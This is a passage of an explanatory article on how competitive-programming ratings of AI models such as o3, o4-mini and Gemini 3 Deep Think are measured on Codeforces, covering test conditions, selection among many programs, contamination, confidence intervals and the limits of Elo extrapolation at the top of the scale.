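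OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating of the 33 models, at 1578. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview came second with 1261, and most of the others ranked in the bottom quarter of human contestants. When they could choose the programming language, nearly all the models wrote Python more than 95% of the time, but the models that the team tested in both Python and C++ had higher ratings in C++, which runs faster.

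For its main results, LiveCodeBench Pro gave each model a single attempt and no tools. Its 584 problems, from Codeforces, university contests and olympiads, all date from before 25 April 2025. The table shows some of the models' results, with the share of problems solved at each difficulty level.

| Model | Rated up to 2000 | Rated 2000–3000 | Rated above 3000 | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
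| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues also gave o4-mini-medium up to ten attempts and o4-mini-high up to three, but neither solved any of the hardest problems, those rated above 3000. In OpenAI's own test, o3 solved three of the 22 problems at that level, with up to ten submissions chosen from 1,162 programs. On each of those three, only 3% to 12% of its programs were correct.

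Medallists from programming olympiads labelled each problem by the skills it requires, so the team could calculate a separate rating for each type. The models did best on problems where standard techniques such as segment trees help a lot, or where the solution can be derived systematically, as in combinatorics (counting arrangements) and dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller cases). On those three types, o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level (2400).

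The models did much worse on problems that depend on one original observation. Most models rated below 1500 on game theory, greedy algorithms (which always take the best immediate step) and problems that require constructing an object with given properties. On interactive problems, where the program must exchange messages with the judge, even o4-mini-high fell to about 1500. Humans' ratings varied less across problem types, so an overall rating describes a person's ability better than it described these models' ability.

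The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by humans of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of its algorithms, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also failed the examples in the problem statement 45 more times. A person can run those examples before submitting, but o3-mini couldn't run code in this test.

### Ratings reported in 2026

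In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a rating of 3455 for a version of Gemini that spends longer on each problem. That rating would have ranked eighth on the human list of 26 May 2026, between Radewoosh and tourist.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives some of the conditions behind the model's rating. The company used the 222 problems rated above 1500 by the website clist.by from all Codeforces contests between April and October 2025. It allowed a single attempt, which is stricter than the ten allowed for o3. Leaving out the easy problems probably matters little, since a model at this level would solve nearly all of them. The note omits the rating formula, the treatment of time and the computing power used, all of which could matter more.

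On the information page for its V4 series, the Chinese developer DeepSeek rated its own V4-Pro-Max at 3206, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts V4-Pro-Max 23rd among the humans on the Codeforces leaderboard.

In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a rating of 3471 for a newer model, which would have been seventh on the May list. It also gives V4-Pro 3348, 142 points above the earlier figure for V4-Pro-Max. An updated model, different settings or different contests could each explain the gap. This gap is far larger than the 16 points between the new DeepSeek model and Gemini 3 Deep Think, so those 16 points are no reason to think that one is the better programmer.

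Some developers publish more detail about how they test. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a test on 40 contests from January to July 2025, with up to eight submissions per problem, an allowance for penalties and a limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per response. The table compares the test conditions for five of the ratings above.

| | AlphaCode | o3 | o1-mini in *CodeElo* | o4-mini-high in *LiveCodeBench Pro* | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
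|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1238 | 2724 | 1578 | 2116 | 3455 |
| Test set | 10 contests | 12 contests | 54 contests | 584 problems | 222 problems |
| Attempts per problem | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Submission time | Simulated two-hour clock | Median score of humans who solved the problem | First minute | Ignored | Not stated |
| Penalty for wrong attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
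| Computing budget | 7,500 chips for the whole contest | 1,162 programs per problem | Default settings | About 24,000 tokens per problem, on average | Not stated |
| Published uncertainty | Results of three evaluations | None | Standard deviation of about 50 | Error bars for some results by type | None |

### Many programs, few submissions

Codeforces limits what contestants gain from repeated submissions, but not how many programs they may write and discard before submitting. A person has time to write only a few, while an AI system can write thousands, and its rating then depends on how well it picks among them.

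OpenAI's results for each problem let us estimate how much this helped o3. A single program chosen at random for each problem would have solved about 46 of the 102 on average, and ten chosen at random would have solved about 62. With ten chosen by the scoring function, o3 solved 73. The first three rows of the table show the ratings fitted to these totals, using the likelihood above without a prior. The other rows are published figures for two more OpenAI systems.

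| System | Programs submitted | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One at random | about 2100 |
| o3 | Ten at random | about 2500 |
| o3 | Ten chosen from 1,162 | about 2800 |
| o1-ioi | No filtering | 1807 |
| o1-ioi | Only those that passed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi | Full selection method | 2214 |
| o4-mini-medium | One | 1793 |
| o4-mini-medium | Up to ten | 2334 |

The estimate of 2800 is somewhat above o3's published rating of 2724, which came from its places in the standings. The same model's rating differs by roughly 700 points between the first and third rows, enough to separate a master from an international grandmaster.

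One problem from May 2024 shows how selection works. It had a difficulty rating of 1700, but just nine of o3's 1,162 programs solved it. Ten programs chosen at random would have included a correct one about 8% of the time. The scoring function ranked a correct program fourth, so o3 solved the problem after three failures.

At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi selected 50 submissions per problem and scored 213 points. Random selection would have averaged 156. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The students could not exceed the original limit, so only the 213 is comparable with their scores.

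More submissions helped AlphaCode less. With no limit on submissions, its average place improved from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, and its average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. It solved one problem, rated 900, after 359 wrong attempts.

Whether such selection is fair depends on what the rating is used to show. Contestants may write as many programs as time allows, so generating 1,162 drafts is within the rules, and the rating is a reasonable estimate of how the whole system would place. It is less useful for estimating how often the model's first answer is right, which matters more to someone who uses the model without a scoring function and a lot of computing power.

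Tools affect the rating too. OpenAI reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal for compiling and running programs. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-medium levelled off at 2334 with ten attempts and no terminal, and they attribute most of the remaining gap to tools. With a terminal, a model can check a fast solution by comparing its answers with those of a slow but simple one. Human contestants do this as well, so a test without tools puts the model at a disadvantage.

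### Speed

An AI system can work on all the problems at once, while a person takes them one at a time. Suppose a human and an AI each solve four problems worth 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 points in a two-hour round, with no wrong attempts. The human solves them in minutes 10, 30, 60 and 100 and scores 3,700. If the developers assume that the AI submitted everything in the first minute, it scores 4,980. If the human also solved a fifth problem, worth 2,500 points, in minute 115, their total would be 5,050, only 70 points more than the AI's.

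Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 48.4% assuming the smallest possible time penalties, and in the top 77.2% assuming the largest. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimated that assuming unlimited typing speed adds 200 to 300 rating points.

Developers account for solving time in different ways. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI said that o3's real thinking time, on a large enough computer cluster, would have produced a higher rating. CodeElo assumes that every model answers within a minute. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) assumes that its model submits everything at the start, and warns that the resulting ratings may not be directly comparable with those of humans.

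Speed is an advantage in a contest, so anyone predicting the standings should count it. But a rating that rewards speed will overstate a model's ability to solve problems that the best humans can't.

### The choice of contests

A model's rating also depends on the division of the contests used to test it. In LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high was rated 2235 on educational rounds, which favour textbook techniques, and 1840 on rounds that combine Divisions 1 and 2. In CodeElo, o1-mini was rated 1906 in Division 3 but 1197 in the combined rounds. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating by several hundred points by choosing easier contests.

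In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the conditions. They collected 37 contests from February to September 2025 and tested five models on eight of them, two from each division. DeepSeek v3.1's rating was 1,122 points lower in Division 4 (948) than in Division 2 (2070). Unlike o1-mini, it did worse in the easier division, so there may be no simple correction that works for every model.

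They also changed the order in which a model's programs count as submitted. If a model generates several programs for a problem and some are wrong, the developers can count the correct one last or first, and counting it first avoids any penalty. The order changed a model's rating in a single contest by as much as 394 points. The average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

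Repeating the test under the same conditions also produced different ratings. In three runs on the same eight contests, MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832, 1503 and 1483, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. Zheng, Dong and colleagues used only two contests per division, and their tests, which a language model wrote, may accept some wrong programs. The largest differences they found show what can go wrong in a small test and are not typical errors.

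Still, a similar discrepancy has appeared in practice. Zheng, Dong and colleagues point out that DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model and later gave 1530 for the same version. On LiveCodeBench Pro, with one attempt per problem, R1's rating was 1442.

### Problems the model may have seen

Codeforces problems and their solutions stay online after a round. If they enter a model's training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory, which human contestants could not have done during the contest. Researchers call this contamination. If o3 had solved five of its 73 problems this way, the rating fitted above would be about 140 points too high.

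The usual safeguard is to test only on contests held after the model's training data ends. Li and colleagues did this for AlphaCode, and OpenAI did it for o3. OpenAI also searched the training data for text resembling the test problems and found no sign that o3 had seen them. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues collected problems as they appeared in contests, before anyone could publish a solution.

Choosing problems by date isn't enough to protect a test if the model can search the web for solutions during it. Old collections of problems carry a greater risk that the model has already seen the solutions. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) fits ratings to problem difficulty much as LiveCodeBench Pro does, but takes its problems from CodeContests, a dataset that Li and colleagues released with AlphaCode in 2022. Google tested Gemini 3 Deep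 Think on recent contests, but its evaluation note doesn't include the cutoff date of the model's training data.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that the ratings of three models dropped sharply on newer contests. The rating of o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds. Contamination of the older problems could explain this, but they suggest other causes. Problem-setters may have begun to choose problems that are hard for AI models, to discourage cheating, or the style of the contests may have changed for other reasons. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare each model's results on old problems and new ones of the same type and difficulty.

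## How precise is a rating based on a few contests?

OpenAI based o3's rating of 2724 on 12 contests and published no uncertainty interval with it. A different set of 12 contests would have given a different rating, and the size of the difference depends on how much performance ratings vary between contests.

### Why results vary

A round has five to ten problems, and Codeforces uses 35 topic tags, so every round leaves out many topics. A geometry specialist does better in a round with two geometry problems than in a round with none. The choice of topics affects AI systems' results more than people's, because AI systems' ability varies more between topics.

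A single problem can also greatly change a result. In the last of OpenAI's 12 contests, o3 solved three of the six problems. Fitting a rating to the difficulty of those problems gives about 2450. Two of o3's 1,162 programs solved a fourth problem, but the scoring function selected neither. If it had selected one, the fitted rating would have been about 2860.

The jump is so large because few of the six problems were near o3's level. *Contest imbalance metrics* (onepersonintheuniverse, 2026) proposes a measure of such gaps in difficulty, based on the number of people who solved each problem. The measure is low when difficulty rises smoothly through the round. Where there is a large gap, many contestants solve exactly the same problems, so their ranking depends on speed. In a two-hour round, someone who spends 20 extra minutes finding a bug loses 80 points on a 1,000-point problem and can drop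 hundreds of places as a result.

Near the top, a difference of one place can change a performance rating by 100 points or more. Against the ten highest-rated humans of May 2026, an AI would have a performance rating of about 3950 if it finished second, 3800 if it finished third and 3700 if it finished fourth. *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches* (Batty, 2019) builds this into its rating formula by measuring performance on a logarithmic scale of rank, where moving from second place to first counts as much as moving from 200th to 100th.

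AI systems add their own randomness, because a model usually writes a different program each time it attempts a problem. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran DeepSeek v3.1 more than once on the same Division 1 contest. It solved one problem in one run and none in another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points. That one problem would change an average over eight contests by 168 points.

### How large the variation is

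The Elo curve implies how much a human contestant's performance varies from contest to contest. Codeforces user greateric writes the curve with a scale of 173.7 points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. A logistic distribution with that scale has a standard deviation of 173.7 × π/√3, or about 315 points, which represents the spread of the difference between two contestants' performances. If both vary equally and independently, each has a standard deviation of 315/√2, or about 223 points per contest.

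In *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, Ebtekar and Liu tested how well ratings predict contest results. They used 1,087 Codeforces contests held up to October 2020 and left out people who had entered fewer than five. The contestant with the higher Codeforces rating finished ahead or tied in 78.3% of pairs. A contestant's rank differed from the predicted one by an average of 14.9% of the field, or about 450 places in a typical contest of 3,000 people. On TopCoder, where a round has three problems and lasts 75 minutes, the average error was 18.5%. Results probably vary more in shorter contests, although TopCoder's fields were also much smaller.

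AI systems vary at least as much. Quan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points per contest for most of their models. They attribute this to the models' limited ability, since a model that solves only one or two problems gains a lot from solving one more. Stronger systems vary too. The table applies the problem-difficulty method to each of o3's contests separately, using the results OpenAI published in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

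| Contest | Problems solved by o3 | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good Bye 2023 | 8 of 9 | 3260 |
| Global Round 26 | 8 of 9 | 3260 |
| EPIC Round, August 2024 | 8 of 10 | 3090 |
| Global Round 25 | 7 of 9 | 3060 |
| Round 941 (Div. 1) | 4 of 6 | 2960 |
| Round 942 (Div. 1) | 5 of 8 | 2900 |
| Round 947 | 6 of 9 | 2790 |
| CodeTON Round 8 | 7 of 9 | 2770 |
| Hello 2024 | 7 of 9 | 2740 |
| Round 934 (Div. 1) | 4 of 8 | 2600 |
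| Round 969 (Div. 1) | 3 of 6 | 2450 |
| Pinely Round 3 | 6 of 10 | 2290 |

The average rating is about 2850, with a standard deviation of about 300. The same system could perform at the level of a legendary grandmaster in one contest and below international master in another.

### An illustrative interval

The average performance rating over n contests has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. A 95% confidence interval extends t standard errors on either side of the average. The value of t comes from the t distribution, which accounts for s being an estimate. It is 2.20 for 12 contests and approaches 1.96 as the number of contests grows.

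As an illustration, suppose that an AI's performance ratings have a standard deviation of 250 points, between the human and AI figures above. With 12 contests, the standard error is 250/√12, or 72 points, and the interval is 2.20 × 72, or plus or minus 159. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of contests, so an interval of plus or minus 50 needs roughly 96 of them. If the AI's average is 3500, it would place seventh on the list of 26 May 2026, with these ranges:

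| Contests | 95% interval | Place among the humans |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3341 to 3659 | 2nd to 11th or lower |
| 96 | 3450 to 3550 | 5th to 8th |

With 12 contests, the AI could be better than every human but one, or outside the top ten. With 96, its place would be uncertain by only a few positions.

Few developers could collect 96 suitable contests. OpenAI's 12 contests span a little over eight months and don't include every round open to Division 1 contestants. Even at twice that pace, collecting 96 contests would take nearly three years, and a developer who used older contests would risk testing the model on problems from its training data. Quan and colleagues reached 54 contests in six months by using mostly easier divisions. They estimate the standard deviation of their overall averages at about 50 points, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 100 points.

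For o3, a standard deviation of 300 gives an interval of about plus or minus 190 around the published rating of 2724. That range is about 2530 to 2920, or from grandmaster to just below legendary grandmaster. The interval is only a rough guide, because OpenAI calculated the rating from o3's places in the standings and the 300 comes from problem difficulties.

Human ratings are uncertain too. If the latest contest makes up a quarter of a Codeforces rating, as rng_58 estimated, the rating is only as precise as a plain average of seven contests, however many the person has entered. With a standard deviation of 223 points, its standard error is about 84 points. The difference between the illustrative AI's rating and one human's then has a standard error of √(72² + 84²), or about 111 points, so even a 200-point lead could be due to chance.

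### Problems in the same contest

Although there are many more problems than contests, problems in the same contest are related, so they are not independent observations. The same small group of people usually writes them, and some are easier and harder versions of one task. OpenAI's test set has 11 such pairs, and o3 solved both versions or neither in nine of them. If o3's 102 problems were independent, the rating fitted to all of them, about 2830, would have a standard error of 70 points and an interval of plus or minus 137.

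Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. The usual formula treats each question's score as independent. The clustered formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores in each group always match, every group counts as a single observation. Miller tested Anthropic models and found that the clustered error was three times the usual one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger than usual on RACE-H, another reading test.

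For o3, this method compares the number of problems solved in each contest with the number predicted by a rating of 2830. The model solved eight problems in Good Bye 2023, against a predicted 6.7, and six in Pinely Round 3, against a predicted 8.0. Treating the differences for the 12 contests as the independent observations raises the standard error from 70 to about 93 points and widens the interval from ±137 to about ±205 points. Twelve contests are too few to measure this increase accurately, but keeping the smaller standard error would mean assuming there is no increase.

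Adjusting for difficulty is essential here. Clustering lowers the standard error of o3's unadjusted solve rate from 4.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Every round mixes easy and hard problems by design, so the solve rate varies less between rounds than it would across random sets of problems. A developer who checked only the solve rate might wrongly conclude that clustering also makes the rating more precise.

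### Running the system again

Running the AI again on the same contests is much easier than finding new ones, but it removes only part of the error. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from an unlimited supply of possible questions, and splits the variance of the average score in two:

Var = (V_questions + V_answers / K) / n

V_questions is the variance from which questions the test happens to include, V_answers is the variance between a model's answers to the same question, and K is the number of times it answers each one. A larger K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, answering six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

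The same split works for contests. Suppose the illustrative 250 points combine a standard deviation of 200 between contests with 150 between runs (200² + 150² = 250²). With 12 contests, these are the intervals:

| Runs of each contest | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±159 |
| 4 | ±136 |
| 10 | ±131 |
| No limit | ±127 |

Ten runs of 12 contests produce 120 performance ratings. A developer who treated these as coming from 120 separate contests would report an interval of about plus or minus 45, roughly a third of the correct width. The remaining error comes from the choice of contests, since those 12 may happen to suit the AI.

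Lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, doesn't help either. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Its answers to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that.

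Repeated runs still help show how much of a model's variation is random. They also help in comparing two models, which should take the same contests. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences, so that anything that makes a question hard for both models cancels out. If two models each have a standard deviation of 250 and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference between them is plus or minus 159 over 12 shared contests, compared with about 212 if each takes a different set of 12.

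### Resampling whole contests

The bootstrap, a method of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for these groups without a special formula. To use it on o3's results, a researcher would draw 12 contests at random from the 12 in the table, putting each one back after drawing it, so some contests would appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher would then calculate the rating from that set, keeping each contest's problems together, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratings form the interval. Drawing individual problems instead would treat them as independent again.

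Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but useful for complicated calculations. Finding the rating that best fits many sets of standings is one such calculation. If each contest has several runs, the researcher must also keep those runs together. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that offers bootstraps and clustered errors for tests of language models, including tests with repeated answers to the same question.

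With few contests, the bootstrap interval is somewhat too narrow. For the average of o3's 12 fitted ratings, resampling gives a standard error of about 83 points, compared with 87 from the usual formula, and an interval of about plus or minus 164 instead of 192. Resampling also can't produce a kind of contest missing from the original set, so if none of the 12 had an interactive problem, none of the resampled sets would either.

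### Choosing what to report

An interval assumes that nobody chose the contests because of their results. In the table, the six contests that went best for o3 average about 3090, and the six that went worst average about 2610. With the same programs, a developer that published only one half could change the reported rating by nearly 500 points by choosing which half. The interval wouldn't reveal this selection, because the results vary less within each half than across the full set.

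Leaving out contests for practical reasons can have a similar effect. OpenAI excluded one contest because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. Models tend to do badly on such problems, so the exclusion may have helped o3. If o3 had performed at 2300 in that contest, its average fitted rating would have dropped by about 42 points. OpenAI used every other Division 1 contest it had access to from after the training data ended. During training, it monitored progress on a separate set, mostly from Division 2, and built the Division 1 set only once those results were strong. That reduces the risk that it picked the version of o3 that happened to do best on the final test.

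Reporting only the best of several models or runs also inflates ratings. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each on a different set of 12 contests, and reports the highest rating. With a standard error of 72 points, that rating will be about 110 points too high on average. If all ten take the same contests and differ only in the randomness of their runs, the excess is about 67 points. In tests by Zheng, Dong and colleagues, MiniMax-M2's best run was 226 points above the average of its three runs.

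To keep luck from inflating a reported rating, a developer should choose the contests and the model in advance, or test the winning model again on new contests and report only the second result. A developer that has compared several models should also say how many, so that readers can allow for the chance that one scored well by luck.

### Errors in problem difficulty

Ratings fitted to problem difficulty have another source of error, because the difficulties are also estimates. These estimates are quite precise for problems that thousands of people attempted, but less precise for the hardest problems, which only a handful of people solved.

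Suppose 60 contestants, all rated 3000, attempt a problem and three of them solve it. A 5% success rate corresponds to a difficulty of about 3510. But the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 14%, or difficulties from about 3790 down to 3320. One more solver would have lowered the estimate by about 50 points.

The difficulty ratings of real problems can be much further off. A user's post, *A bug in Codeforces*, points out that in CodeTON Round 4, problem H was rated easier (2900) than problem G (3200), although only three people solved H and 21 solved G. According to galen_colin, a contestant who looked into several such cases, one of the three was jiangly, another held only the expert title but finished fifth, and the third was rainboy, who starts each contest with the hardest problem and keeps a rating below 2300. The formula uses the solvers' ratings, so a hard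 problem looks easier when a badly underrated contestant solves it.

Two of galen_colin's other examples were in OpenAI's test set. Problem I of Pinely Round 3 had a difficulty of 1900 and problem H of Hello 2024 had a difficulty of 2000, yet nobody with a valid result solved either during the contest. The Hello 2024 problem took galen_colin six to eight hours. Rainboy was the first to solve each problem afterward, and galen_colin suspects that Codeforces mistakenly counted those solutions. None of o3's 1,162 programs solved either problem.

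Galen_colin thinks both should be rated 3500. With that change, o3's fitted rating would rise from about 2740 to 3120 in Hello 2024, and from 2290 to 2500 in Pinely Round 3. The rating fitted to all 102 problems would rise by about 55 points. OpenAI's published rating would not change, because it depends on o3's places in the standings. In the problem-difficulty method, rating a problem too low always lowers the AI's rating, whether or not the AI solves it.

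The difficulty scale also stops at 3500, so a problem that should be rated 3700 is rated 3500. Ten of OpenAI's 102 problems had that rating. o3 solved none of them, so the limit had little effect on its result, but the effect grows as systems improve. A system rated near 3500 solves almost all the easier problems, so its rating depends mainly on the hardest ones, which have the least reliable difficulty ratings. Using ratings from other sites isn't a complete solution. In a reply to galen_colin, one user said that Codeforces was working on better difficulty ratings, but also pointed to strange ones on clist.by, whose ratings Google used to select problems for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

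### What Elo-MMR adds

A rating system can also track how uncertain each rating is. Elo-MMR, from Ebtekar and Liu, starts with a range of plausible skill levels for each contestant and narrows it as results come in. It treats a contestant's skill as changing slowly and their performance in each contest as varying around that skill with standard deviation β.

After each contest, Elo-MMR estimates everyone's performance from the standings and combines it with what the earlier contests showed. Leaving aside changes in skill, the remaining uncertainty σ is given by

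1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + n/β²

where σ₀ is the uncertainty before any contests and n is the number of contests. Suppose σ₀ is 350 and β is 250. After one contest, σ is about 203 points, and after 12 it is about 71. That is almost the same as the 72 in the illustrative interval, since 12 contests outweigh the starting assumption.

People improve with practice and get worse without it, so Elo-MMR adds some uncertainty between contests. By default, its published code, *elo_mmr.rs*, sets β to 200 points and the level at which a regular contestant's uncertainty settles to 80 points. Together, these values imply that skill typically changes by about 35 points per contest. They are settings rather than measurements, but they would give an established contestant an interval of about ±157 points. An AI model whose weights stay the same doesn't gain or lose skill between contests, so its uncertainty can keep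 shrinking as it enters more of them.

Elo-MMR also limits the effect of unusually good or bad results. It assumes that extreme performances are more common than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would predict, so it gives less weight to those far from the contestant's rating. With the default β, a performance 800 points away counts about a quarter as much as one close to the rating. Codeforces has no such limit. The limit is clearly an improvement when a person loses their internet connection during a contest, but less clearly so for an AI, because a collapse on an unfamiliar type of problem may be a real weakness that the rating ought to reflect.

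Ebtekar and Liu also prove that a contestant can never raise their Elo-MMR rating by doing worse on purpose. This was possible in TopCoder's system because it amplified rating changes for inconsistent contestants. Someone could do badly on purpose to become "volatile" and then gain more points from later successes than they had lost.

Ebtekar, posting on Codeforces as EbTech, reported that the Canadian contest site DMOJ had adopted Elo-MMR, and also announced a collaboration with another site, CodeChef. Elo-MMR's predictions are only slightly better than those of the Codeforces formula. On the Codeforces data, it predicted 78.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.3% for the Codeforces formula, and its average error in rank was 14.7% of the field, compared with 14.9%. Even on simulated contestants who behaved as the Bayesian model assumes, its average error was 12.8%. Most of the error therefore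 comes from variation between contests, which no formula can remove.

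## What can a rating show when almost no humans are that good?

Thousands of people compete at about the level of a system rated 1500, so anyone can check its rating against their results. Only a handful of people compete near the top of the scale, and they seldom do so on the same day.

### How many rivals there are

On the Codeforces list of 26 May 2026, two contestants were within 200 points of Benq, the leader, and seven were within 400. By the Elo formula, only those seven had a better than 1-in-11 chance of finishing ahead of Benq in a given contest. The table adds three earlier lists, two from Codeforces in April 2024 and February 2025, and one that appeared in September 2024 beside a user's question on the site, *Rating Formula*.

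| List | Leader | Others within 200 points | Others within 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | ecnerwala, 3649 | at least 9 | at least 9 |
| September 2024 | tourist, 4009 | 0 | 6 |
| February 2025 | tourist, 3856 | 3 | 7 |
| May 2026 | Benq, 3792 | 2 | 7 |

In July 2026, a Chinese news article, 网易's *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500*, reported a rating above 3500 for an AI agent from Nanjing and Tsinghua universities. Only six people on the May list were rated that high.

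Few of these people enter any one round. Codeforces Round 1094, in spring 2026, was open to both of the top divisions. Of the ten people ranked highest on Codeforces two days before the round, seven, including the top four, had exactly the same rating afterwards. They probably did not take part, because a rated round nearly always changes a contestant's rating. The other three all lost points. Benq and VivaciousAubergine, ranked first and second, still had the same ratings in mid-May and on 26 May, so they had apparently entered no rated round in that time.

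If each of the ten entered three rounds in ten, independently of the others, the top three would meet about once in 37 rounds.

### Beyond the end of the human scale

If a developer reports a rating 400 points above Benq's, nobody has ever been rated that high, so the number is a prediction from the Elo curve that Benq would finish ahead of the model in about one contest in 11. For a lead of 800 points, the prediction is one in 101. A test of 12 contests would then have an 89% chance of including no loss to Benq, so it could hardly distinguish a lead of 800 points from a lead of 1,200.

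The prediction also depends on the shape of the curve. Lecture notes on chess ratings from the University at Buffalo include a graph with two candidates, the logistic curve and one based on the normal distribution. If both give the stronger player a 76% chance at a lead of 200 points, they disagree about larger leads:

| Lead | Chance of an upset, logistic curve | Chance of an upset, normal curve |
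|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 90,000 |

An AI that finished ahead of Benq 99.9% of the time would be rated 1,200 points higher than him on one curve and about 870 points higher on the other.

There is little evidence on which curve is more accurate for very unequal contestants. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* reports that Codeforces ratings ordered 78.3% of pairs correctly, but that figure combines closely matched pairs with very unequal ones. Batty measured accuracy on TopCoder as the average distance between expected and actual rank on a logarithmic scale. The scale gives the top places more weight, but the average covers every contestant in every rated round, so the best few barely affect it. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI checked its rating method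 against known human ratings, so it could not test the method above the highest of those ratings.

The limited evidence gives reason for caution about rating gaps at the top. EbTech noted that tourist led CodeChef, another contest site, by more than 1,000 points. If a point there meant what it does on Codeforces, a rival 1,000 points behind would finish ahead of tourist about once in 317 contests. On Codeforces, tourist's lead over second place was 236 points in September 2024, near tourist's peak. According to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, the Codeforces formula contains "ad hoc heuristics to distinguish top players", so the gaps at the top partly reflect how its designers chose to separate people.

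The curve also doesn't account for occasional total failures by AI systems. Suppose a server fault or a misread input format makes a system fail completely in one contest out of 50. Then even a much weaker contestant will finish ahead of it at least 2% of the time, so its true lead over anyone can't exceed about 680 points, however good it is at solving the problems.

### An entrant that always wins

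Extrapolation becomes unavoidable when an AI finishes first in every contest. Maximum likelihood, the method OpenAI used for o3, chooses the rating that makes the observed results most probable. To apply it to first places, we need the chance of beating a whole field at once. A standard extension of the Elo model gives it as

P(first) = 10^(R/400) / (10^(R/400) + Σ 10^(R_i/400))

where R is the AI's rating and the R_i are the ratings of its rivals. With a single rival, this is the ordinary Elo formula. Against the ten highest-rated humans of May 2026, it gives these chances:

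| AI's rating | Wins one contest | Wins three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3600 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4000 | 53% | 15% |
| 4400 | 92% | 77% |
| 4800 | 99.1% | 97% |
| 5200 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Three wins in a row are more probable at a rating of 4400 than at 4000, and more probable still at 4800. The likelihood keeps rising toward 1 as the rating increases, so no finite rating fits best. The wins make ratings such as 3600 very implausible but set no upper limit, so they give only a lower bound.

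A developer can still publish a finite rating by adding a prior, as LiveCodeBench Pro does, but how far the prior lowers the estimate depends on the developer's assumptions about ratings that no one has observed. The CodeElo equation, which Zheng, Dong and colleagues also use, makes the problem easy to miss because it gives every first place against the May top ten the same rating of about 3950. An AI that won a hundred such contests would still average about 3950.

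### What the Codeforces formula does with a winning streak

The site's own formula, which updates an existing rating, would give a winning AI a finite rating that kept growing. Let E be the number of rivals the formula expects to finish ahead of the AI, so that its seed is 1 + E. If the AI wins, its actual rank is 1, and the geometric mean of the two is

√((1 + E) × 1) ≈ 1 + E/2

when E is small. The formula then looks for the rating R at which the seed would have been 1 + E/2, which means halving the expected number of rivals ahead. Far above the field, every 400 points divides that number by ten, so halving it takes 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. The rating moves halfway to R and gains 60.

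The next win halves the number again and adds another 60 points. An AI rated closer to the other contestants gains somewhat more from each win. If it entered at 4000 and repeatedly beat the May top ten, it would gain about 81, 74, 70 and 67 points from its first four wins, before the corrections for inflation, and would reach roughly 4670 after ten. A single second place would then lower its rating by about 275 points.

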